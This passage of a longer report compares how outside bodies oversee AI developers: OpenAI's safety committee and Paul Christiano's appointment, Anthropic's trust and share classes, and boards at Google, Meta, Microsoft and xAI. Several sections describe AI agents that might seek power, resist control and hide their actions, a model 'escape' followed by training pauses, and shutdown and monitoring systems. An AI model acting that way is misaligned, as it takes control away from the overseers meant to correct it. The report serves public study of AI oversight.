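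According to OpenAI's 2024 description of the committee, its members meet regularly with the company's safety and security teams. Those teams know far more about the models than a few assistants at the nonprofit could. That is an advantage, but it leaves the committee dependent on the people whose work it reviews. Even three or four engineers who reported only to the committee and could look at test records themselves would make the committee much less likely to miss a warning. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish figures for the money, people and technology it provides to the committee, and to explain how it informed the members about each incident.

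The committee also needs employees to speak up. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who then wrote to the committee and two other bodies because these "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three warned that the company's handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI accused them of breaking its policies on sensitive information and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Whoever is right about the dismissals, fear among staff would weaken this committee's oversight more than that of a regulator with its own inspectors.

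### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI published its account of the incident, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the committee. If nobody has left since 2024, this gives the committee five members, two of whom have no vote on the company's board.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was now "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

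Christiano's argument starts with recursive self-improvement, in which automated researchers find methods that produce better automated researchers. Limited computing power and diminishing returns might slow this loop, but he thinks the evidence, though uncertain, suggests they might not slow it enough. In that case, six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI has predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months. Christiano's own estimate ranges from several months to several years.

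The other half of the argument is about training. Developers use reinforcement learning to make agents get as much reward as they can, and an agent that has learned to want reward, or something correlated with it, might seek power, resist control and hide what it has done. Christiano wrote that public evidence from recent incidents suggests this is more than a theoretical possibility. If someone then built superintelligence without much better alignment, he expects that people would permanently lose control of it and that most people could die.

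Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. If the first year passes safely, these figures imply a risk of about 11.5% over the following two, or nearly 6% a year. He presents them as a rough statement of his beliefs, not the output of a precise model, but few company directors have said publicly that their industry might kill most people within three years.

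He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee currently does poorly by that standard, because outsiders can't check why it delayed two models or what it did about the Hugging Face incident.

Christiano also kept his government post at CAISI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself from CAISI's dealings with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Without the recusal from evaluations, he could have examined the models of OpenAI's competitors while overseeing OpenAI. It also means that CAISI loses his help with testing, which had been part of his work there.

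Christiano, like Kolter, is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to fill the second nonprofit-only seat that California required by late October. The Foundation mentioned the 2025 commitments when it announced his appointment but did not say that he fills this seat. The memorandum calls for "at least one current" Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was a current director by the deadline, so his appointment probably meets this requirement.

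But OpenAI's page about its structure had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving exclusively on the nonprofit's board, which suggests that someone would give up a vote on the company's board. If an existing director had done that, eight of the Foundation's ten directors would have sat on both boards. OpenAI instead added an expert as a new director, so nine of the eleven still sit on both.

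### Releases, training and internal use

Christiano worries most about a danger that would arise inside a laboratory, where AI systems improve their successors before any customer sees them. The committee's power over this internal work is much less certain than its power over releases.

There is a good argument that the committee's authority extends to training. The 2024 consent covers practices in model development as well as deployment, and the memorandum extends the approval right to the company's actions in that whole area. Pausing a dangerous training run is plainly a safety measure. On this reading, the company should need the committee's approval for its rules on restarting a run after an escape, for example.

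The counterargument is that the memorandum names no measure more drastic than halting a release. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) likewise mentioned only a power to delay releases. The phrase "safety and security" doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets the phrase. Not For Private Gain had to ask whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

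The broader reading seems better, since "development" would otherwise mean very little. But OpenAI doesn't appear to treat the committee as the body that decides whether training may continue. The company announced its 2026 training pauses as its own decisions. In 卜's account of the September guidelines on safety cases, senior company leaders hold the veto over a training run, while the committee can read the safety case.

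OpenAI could almost immediately carry out an order to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system behind its 35-second shutdowns. The system tracks every research job in which a model is running. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it breaks down itself. The company could easily add a rule that the committee's chair may give the order, which would remove most of the doubt about training.

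Internal use raises the same difficulty. By November OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models inside the company, including every one that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Monitoring makes it more likely that someone will notice a problem, but that person will be an OpenAI employee, and the committee will learn of the problem only if staff report it up to them. OpenAI could also use its most capable model in-house for a year to design the next one, without releasing anything. During that year it would not reach the step that most clearly requires the committee's approval.

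## The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board

Anthropic's main outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees that elects most of the company's directors. The directors can hold back a model release but the trust cannot, so its control over models is less direct than that of OpenAI's safety committee. None of the trustees sat on Anthropic's board in autumn 2026, whereas OpenAI's two boards have members in common.

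Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, as it finished a private funding round. Its PBC status already let directors put safety ahead of profit, but stockholders could replace directors who did so. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains the remedy, a special class of stock, Class T, that only the trustees hold. This stock would let them elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The increases depended on time and funding milestones, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The board has since grown to seven seats, four of which the trust elects.

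### Who the trustees are

Lichtenberg lists the four trustees in office when Anthropic filed for its stock market listing on October 26, 2026. The fifth seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating and belongs to a group of scientists who advise the government on national security.

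Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither the founders nor the investors pick them. They are paid, but Anthropic says they hold no equity and do not share in its profits. A trustee therefore loses no money if delaying a model costs Anthropic billions of dollars. The trust also avoids the OpenAI Foundation's problem of having most of its wealth in stock of the company it oversees.

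The trust's membership changes quickly. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a specialist in law and international affairs whose appointment Anthropic announced in January, was no longer a trustee by then. Half of the trustees at the time of the filing had served for less than five months. New trustees may bring fresh judgement, but they also depend more on what the company tells them.

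Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. AI safety expertise is hard to find in the four biographies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

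The trustees' main job is to choose and dismiss directors, and people who have run large institutions are probably better at that than most machine learning researchers. But if the directors misjudged a technical danger, the trustees would have to recognise the mistake before they could act, and they have nobody with the technical knowledge that Paul Christiano brings to OpenAI's committee.

### Advance notice without a veto

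Anthropic's charter, as amended in September, requires advance notice to the trust of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The notice is presumably meant to give the trust time to act through its directors.

Suppose Anthropic planned to give another company a copy of a very powerful model, and the trustees thought this reckless. They could advise the board against it. If the directors they had elected were not persuaded, the trustees could remove them and elect others, who might then vote to stop the transfer. Each step would take time, and the trustees could not give the new directors orders, because those directors would owe their fiduciary duty to Anthropic. An ordinary release might not trigger the notice,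 since customers who use Claude over the internet never receive a copy of the model.

A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust can block important decisions. This is true of one kind of decision, since converting the Class T share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent. The description would be misleading if applied to decisions about models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees do not approve individual products, and influence them mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

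There is a reasonable defence of this. Shah and Fontaine each run another organisation, and a small group of outsiders would struggle to judge test results that Anthropic's own staff find ambiguous. Directors get more information, and stockholders can sue them. If the trust also had a veto, the directors might treat safety as somebody else's responsibility.

Replacing directors is slow, and Anthropic's trustees may have only days to stop a dangerous release. OpenAI's committee can halt a release directly, though its members are less independent of OpenAI than the trustees are of Anthropic. A veto limited to the most capable models, perhaps lasting only 30 days, would give the trustees time to replace directors without having to run the business themselves.

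The trustees also have some less formal influence. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy required executives to bring high-risk cases to them as well as to the board. The contents page of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists a closing commentary from the trust, and the company intends to publish such a report every year. Trustees who had failed to persuade the company could use the commentary to tell the public, although Anthropic publishes the report.

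### Three directors against three

When loops described the board in early October 2026, it looked like this:

| Who elects the directors | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred stockholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |

Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Razavi works for the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell is a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic did not announce who appointed Liddell, and loops inferred by elimination that the trust did.

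If every seat were full, the trust's directors could outvote the others four to three. The vacancy left three on each side. A motion that wins only three of six votes ordinarily fails, so the trust's directors should still have been able to block a proposal, though not to pass one on their own.

The charter took that power away. By loops' reading, the chief executive can break a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei is a director, so he would normally qualify. If the two Amodeis and Razavi voted to release a model and the trust's three directors voted against, Dario Amodei could break the tie in favour of release. With a fourth trust director also voting against, the motion would fail by four votes to three.

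One empty seat was therefore enough to let the chief executive decide votes on which the board split evenly. He would very likely have a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal and could not break a tie, but he would keep his job anyway because three votes out of six would not remove him.

The board may rarely divide this way. Nothing obliges the trust's directors to vote together, and Hastings may well agree with Dario Amodei more often than with Liddell. The count matters when the founders want to go ahead and the outsiders do not, which is the situation Anthropic built the trust for.

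In April 2026, about three years after creating the trust, Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment had given directors chosen by the trust a majority of the board. The majority lasted less than seven weeks, until Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty in October, and loops urged the trust to fill it. The vacancy broke no rule, because Anthropic promises the trust in its S-1 a majority of the board's "authorized members", a count that includes empty seats.

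The gradual start is easier to defend than the vacancy. Investors had funded Anthropic before anyone knew how the trustees would behave, and transferring power in phases let both sides learn. Good board candidates are scarce, because many technology executives run companies that buy from Anthropic or compete with it. But the trustees can remove any director they elect, so they could have appointed someone temporarily while they searched. Leaving the seat open for at least four months was a poor use of the trust's main power.

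### Five classes of stock

The tie-break belongs to the charter that applied before Anthropic's listing, and loops expected the company to amend the charter again just before the sale. In the S-1, Anthropic set out five classes of common stock for its life as a public company:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
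| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

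Anthropic's Class N stock has almost no votes, unlike OpenAI's Class N stock, which gives the nonprofit control. Holding it lets Amazon and Google profit from Anthropic's growth without gaining a say in who runs the company, although the shares generally convert to Class A if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

The general vote covers most stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The new arrangement does not include the preferred stockholders' separate seat. The trust and the founders can therefore together elect the entire board. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

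A limited liability company owns the Class F share, and a majority of its members decides how to cast all of the share's votes, regardless of how much stock each one owns. Popular AI lists the first members as the two Amodeis and five other co-founders: Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Each of the seven also owns about 240 million Class A shares. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which suggests that the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Any four who agree can control the general vote while owning less than 6% of the company.

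Suppose the board has approved a merger with a rival and asks stockholders to approve it. Out of every 1,000 votes, Class F shares carry 501 and Class A shares carry 499. If the founders agree to oppose the merger, they cast 501 votes against it, and it fails even if all 499 Class A votes are in favor. The founders would actually win by more, because they would also vote their own Class A shares.

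If the founders deadlock, with three in favour of the merger, three against and one abstaining, the public shareholders in effect decide the outcome, because under the S-1 the Class F share then generally votes in the same proportions as Class A. If 70% of the Class A votes favour the merger, Class A supplies about 349 votes for it and 150 against. Class F adds about 351 for and 150 against, and the merger passes by roughly 700 to 300.

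A deadlock should be rare while all seven founders remain, because if each of them votes yes or no, one side must have at least four votes. They can fail to reach a majority only if someone abstains or leaves, or if they are choosing between more than two options. A deadlock wouldn't affect the trust's own seats, because the Class T share elects those directors separately.

These terms are now in effect. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and opened at $111.50 after selling for $83 in the offering (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the company raised more than SpaceX did in its record-setting listing that June.

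### Who can overrule or end the trust

For three years, the most serious doubt about the trust was whether stockholders could get rid of it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the watchdog project AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. The company had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

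Anthropic had disclosed that, as a failsafe, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the threshold changed under earlier rules. From November 2024, one route to amendment required 85% of the general stockholders' votes, with a separate 75% threshold for the founders' voting stock. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust.

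The September charter contains no such power. loops found that converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes, and concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

The S-1 shifted the power to overrule the trust towards people inside the company. Class E matters because, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would get a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, left the governance terms on the cover unchanged but said the company would authorise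 Class E immediately before the offering closed, rather than on its completion.

Public investors could not end the trust by themselves under any rule that requires more than half of the general vote, because Class A shares never carry more than 49.9% of it. They would need the founders to support them or, if the deadlock rule applied, to fail to agree.

This better protects the trust from investors, who could previously vote it out, but leaves it exposed to the founders. If the trust's directors tried to stop the founders from training a model, the founders could ask employees to take their side. Employees would be voting on a dispute involving their own bosses, and many own stock that would lose value in a long delay. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), employees also lose their Class E stock if they leave for a competitor,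 so anyone who resigned in protest and joined another laboratory would have no vote.

Still, Anthropic's employees have a defined vote, and they could support the trust by refusing to vote with the founders. That is an improvement on OpenAI's 2023 crisis, when employees had no formal role and nobody had agreed beforehand how many of them it should take to reverse the board's decision.

Some power to overrule the trust is also sensible. Four or five people who elect their own successors could make a terrible mistake or be influenced by someone with bad intentions. Anthropic itself has sometimes called the trust an experiment. But the founders are an odd choice to hold that power, because the trust exists partly to restrain the company they run.

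Under the original terms, the company and groups of stockholders who had owned enough stock for long enough could enforce the trust agreement. Anthropic organised the trust as a purpose trust rather than a charity, so state attorneys general probably do not supervise it as they do OpenAI's nonprofit. If the trustees neglected their duty to the public, Anthropic's investors would be best placed to complain.

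### How much of the secrecy remains

The trust agreement is now public. According to Rijo, Anthropic filed it with the S-1 as Exhibit 99.1 and the founders' agreement as Exhibit 99.2. Four days earlier, the Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz had accurately described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

Companies often keep agreements among their private investors confidential, and loops thought a delay of a month or two before the listing would not matter much. The earlier delay is harder to excuse, because from 2023 Anthropic used the trust as evidence that it would put its mission before profit, and for three years nobody outside the company could check the terms. Anthropic published them when it wanted to sell stock to the public.

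loops had also asked for a Voting Agreement that might bind the trust's choice of directors. Rijo's account of the 33 exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but no document of that name. The trust's deliberations remain private too. loops noted before the listing that the trust did not have to make public filings of its own, so outsiders could learn whom it had elected without learning what it had asked those directors to do, or whether it had ever objected to a model.

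### The founders' power

Founder control is common in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that investors have done well under founders they could not dismiss, but the figures don't measure safety.

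The better defence is that the structure shields Anthropic's founders from stock market pressure. If investors could replace the founders after a bad quarter, the founders would find it much harder to delay a profitable model, even if the trust's directors supported them. Popular AI accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but objects that it also concentrates decisions about safety and access in a small group.

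The founders also have a lot of money at stake. At the offering price, each founder's 240 million shares were worth almost $20 billion, so a 20% fall in the stock would cost each of them about $4 billion on paper. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. That should weaken the financial motive in time, but it won't reduce their control, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how little stock they own. Founders can also sometimes keep the votes attached to shares they donate. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies in the exhibits that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

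Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the exchange's rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. The four board seats the trust fills partly make up for this. If the trust keeps them filled with people willing to disagree with the founders, Anthropic will have a more independent board than most founder-controlled companies. The exchange's rules offer little protection if the trust leaves the seats empty or gives them to the founders' friends.

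The founders will lose their majority if Class F lapses, which happens once fewer than three of the seven have been at the company for 90 days straight. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would still elect most of the board, and the founders could no longer outvote everyone else on the remaining seats. But five founders would have to leave first, and OpenAI's leaders expect to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the trust may become strongest only after the decisions that Anthropic created it for have been made.

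## How Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are governed

Shareholders, rather than a nonprofit or trust, elect the boards of Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Executives answer to those boards and decide which models to build and release. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and at Google's parent company, and Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, while Microsoft has no controlling shareholder.

### Google DeepMind's councils

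Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is part of Google, a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet. In April 2026 Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 27.4% and 25.3% of Alphabet's votes, according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Voting together, they can elect the whole board, on which they both sit, but if they disagreed, the other shareholders' votes would decide the outcome.

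Google has several internal bodies that deal with dangerous models. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. It works with the Responsibility and Safety Council, a review group. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes two more bodies. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and Alphabet directors, advises the board and management on long-term risks.

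The Futures Council at least lets some directors hear about these risks before a crisis. But only the launch forum has a clear power of approval, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether Legg's council could make it refuse a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says only that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, was more definite in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), saying that "we would not be launching" if a model reached a critical capability level without appropriate safeguards. She added that no model had reached that level yet.

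DeepMind has also become less separate from Google. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis stopped running the laboratory day to day and became its chair, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), a message to employees. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that power was shifting from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in California (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

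Weeks later, Google moved about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Their work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the team feared losing access to the Gemini developers' work. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Google responded that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models.

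Testers might be more independent if they didn't report to the people who build the models, but global affairs is an odd place for them because its job is to defend the company's position in public. Google had argued the opposite in *Building for our AI future* in 2024, when it moved other responsible-AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Both moves needed only a management decision.

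### What Alphabet's board oversees

In October 2025 Alphabet's board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee. Its three members have full access to the company's records, facilities and employees, and can hire outside advisers without management's consent. On paper, they have better access than the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee is known to have. But the committee met only once in 2025, and the same three directors make up the audit committee, which met 13 times that year. The risk committee reviews AI "as needed", alongside Alphabet's other legal, policy, reputational and operational risks.

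Before the 2026 annual meeting, a Canadian church pension plan and other investors asked Alphabet to give its audit committee formal oversight of AI. They complained that the board had removed a reference to civil and human rights when it rewrote its committees' charters in October. They pointed out that Microsoft and other companies already give at least one board committee responsibility for AI. The board replied that all the directors regularly discuss AI strategy and that a single committee would add nothing.

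The board's argument is partly reasonable, because AI is too important to Alphabet to leave to three people. But a full board that discusses AI strategy may spend most of its time on data centres and revenue, whereas a committee with a written duty would have to ask about dangerous capabilities. All ten shareholder proposals failed, and Page and Brin's votes were enough to defeat any of them.

### Two failed attempts to involve outsiders

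DeepMind tried for years to limit Google's control over it. When Google bought it in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. They later sought a separate legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they did not think a single company should control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without an agreement. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

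Legal independence might not have given DeepMind much practical freedom. DeepMind relied on Google for money and computers, and its 2019 accounts show that Google wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that a legal right gave them little power when a partner controlled the computers. Still, unlike the head of a Google division, the directors of a separate company with its own mission would have had grounds to refuse an order from Google.

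On March 26, 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members, all from outside the company, were to meet four times that year and advise on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it.

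The council could only give advice, so it would have had little power even if it had survived. Its collapse shows how much an outside body depends on the company that appoints it. Google chose the members without first winning its employees' support, and when the choice became embarrassing, it could end the council without anyone else's consent.

### Mark Zuckerberg's votes

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, controls more than 61% of the votes, according to PRI's shareholder proposal page *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. His control comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Meta (2026) reported that about 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares were represented at its annual meeting in May. The Class B shares were 16% of the shares present but carried 66% of the votes.

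*Meta AGM Results* shows that 26.5% of the votes cast at that meeting supported a proposal on the dual-class structure. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, more than three-quarters of the other votes were in favour. A proposal for oversight of how Meta uses data in AI got 10.2%, so most of the other shareholders apparently did not want it.

Under Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, senior decision-makers inside the company made the final judgment of how risky a frontier model was. Alexandr Wang runs Meta's AI work, and Zuckerberg can overrule him. Meta's directors could legally order Zuckerberg to withhold a model, or dismiss him if he refused. He could then use his shareholder votes to replace them, without needing employees to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did in 2023. The dispute would probably end as OpenAI's did, with the chief executive back in his job and most of the directors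 replaced.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta lets outsiders overrule it on one narrow matter, whether to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board, a group of academics, lawyers, journalists and former politicians, began taking these cases in 2020. Meta has promised to carry out the board's rulings unless doing so would break the law. The board also recommends policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but need not adopt.

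The board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension that May but objected to its having no end date, and gave Facebook six months to reconsider the penalty and choose a proper one. Facebook settled on a two-year suspension.

Meta's Oversight Board has power only over individual cases. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised Meta that April for announcing the changes hastily, but it could not reverse them.

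A developer could copy some of this design for AI. Facebook put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board, so it could not take that money back after an unwelcome ruling. A similar trust could pay a small panel to rule on one question, such as whether the company may release a model that has crossed a biological weapons threshold, with the company still running everything else.

The comparison has limits. The board can read a disputed post, but a panel on AI would need confidential test results and probably its own testers. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but it cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Meta also loses very little money when the board overrules it on a post. Giving outsiders a veto over a product that cost billions of dollars to build would be much harder.

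### Microsoft's promise of human control

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and also builds its own. Under its partnership with OpenAI, it had agreed not to pursue AGI, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) noted, but the October 2025 agreements freed it to do so. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI and co-founded DeepMind, announced a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence.

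In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman describes systems that mostly work on particular problems, such as medical ones, and stay "within limits". He rejects "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". On the group's website, he promises systems that "keep humans in control". Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would put control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told him that accelerating regardless of the consequences would be "a crazy suicide mission".

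Microsoft's approach, as Suleyman describes it, is close to what OpenAI proposed a year later. Neither sets a measurable limit or appoints anyone outside the company to judge whether a system exceeds one. A specialised system is probably easier to control than a general one, but a superhuman system for designing molecules could still be very dangerous. A company can also gradually add specialities until the system is general.

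Suleyman's superiors are best placed to hold him to his promise. Satya Nadella is both Microsoft's chief executive and the chairman of its board. Microsoft's 2025 frontier framework leaves final decisions on deploying high-risk models to executives or their delegates. Each Microsoft share carries one vote and no shareholder comes close to a majority, so investors could together replace the directors, though they are more likely to do so over poor profits than over a dangerous model.

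Microsoft staff have also bypassed an internal check. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the company had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. The test seems to have done no serious harm, but the board could not have stopped it without knowing about it.

### xAI without its public benefit status

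Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. It gave up that status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Hardly anyone noticed for more than a year, until the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the filings. Benzinga reported that xAI had never published the impact reports normally expected of such a company. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI.

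Public benefit corporation status had done little to restrain xAI, because the duty to the public that comes with it is so hard to enforce. But when a company drops even a weak duty without announcing it, outsiders have good reason to distrust its other voluntary commitments.

On February 2, 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX, his rocket company, had bought xAI. Berg (2026) reported in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* that Musk planned to launch data centres into space and list the combined company on the stock market. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), xAI had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. Regulators were also examining xAI because its chatbot, Grok, had spread sexualised images.

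Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) explains, citing the columnist Matt Levine, that a deal like this between listed companies would normally involve a committee of independent directors, a fairness opinion from outside advisers and a shareholder vote, and would probably still lead to a lawsuit. Much of that did not apply because SpaceX was still private. Nevada law also favours controlling shareholders, because people who sue them must plausibly allege knowing misconduct, not just an unfair deal.

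Musk has controlled xAI through SpaceX ever since. SpaceX went public in June 2026, so it now has to disclose far more about its business than xAI did, but its public shareholders can't outvote Musk.

### Chinese developers

The leading Chinese developers also answer mainly to founders or managers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and the hedge fund that paid for it, controls the company. At Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate a majority of the directors. This is somewhat like the right of Anthropic's trust to elect directors, but insiders hold it, and it exists to protect the company's culture. The main outside check is the state. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The government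 can therefore hold back a chatbot's release, though its reviews have focused more on content, including political content, than on loss of control.

### Four boards and one outside body

The four questions give similar answers for Google, Meta and xAI, where whoever controls the votes can replace a board that objects. The Oversight Board is included for comparison:

| Body | What can it see? | What can it stop? | Whom does it depend on? | Who can enforce its decisions? |
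|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's board | Executives' reports, and any records its risk committee requests | Any model | Page and Brin | The board, by dismissing executives, if Page and Brin allow it |
| Meta's board | Mainly executives' reports | Any model, in law | Zuckerberg | The board, until Zuckerberg replaces it |
| Microsoft's board | Mainly executives' reports | Any model | Many shareholders, none with control | The board, by dismissing executives |
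| SpaceX's board, for xAI | Mainly executives' reports | Any model, in law | Musk | The board, if Musk allows it |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Disputed posts and what Meta tells it | Meta's decision on a particular post | A trust that Meta funds | Mainly Meta, which has promised to comply |

### The case for leaving it to the company

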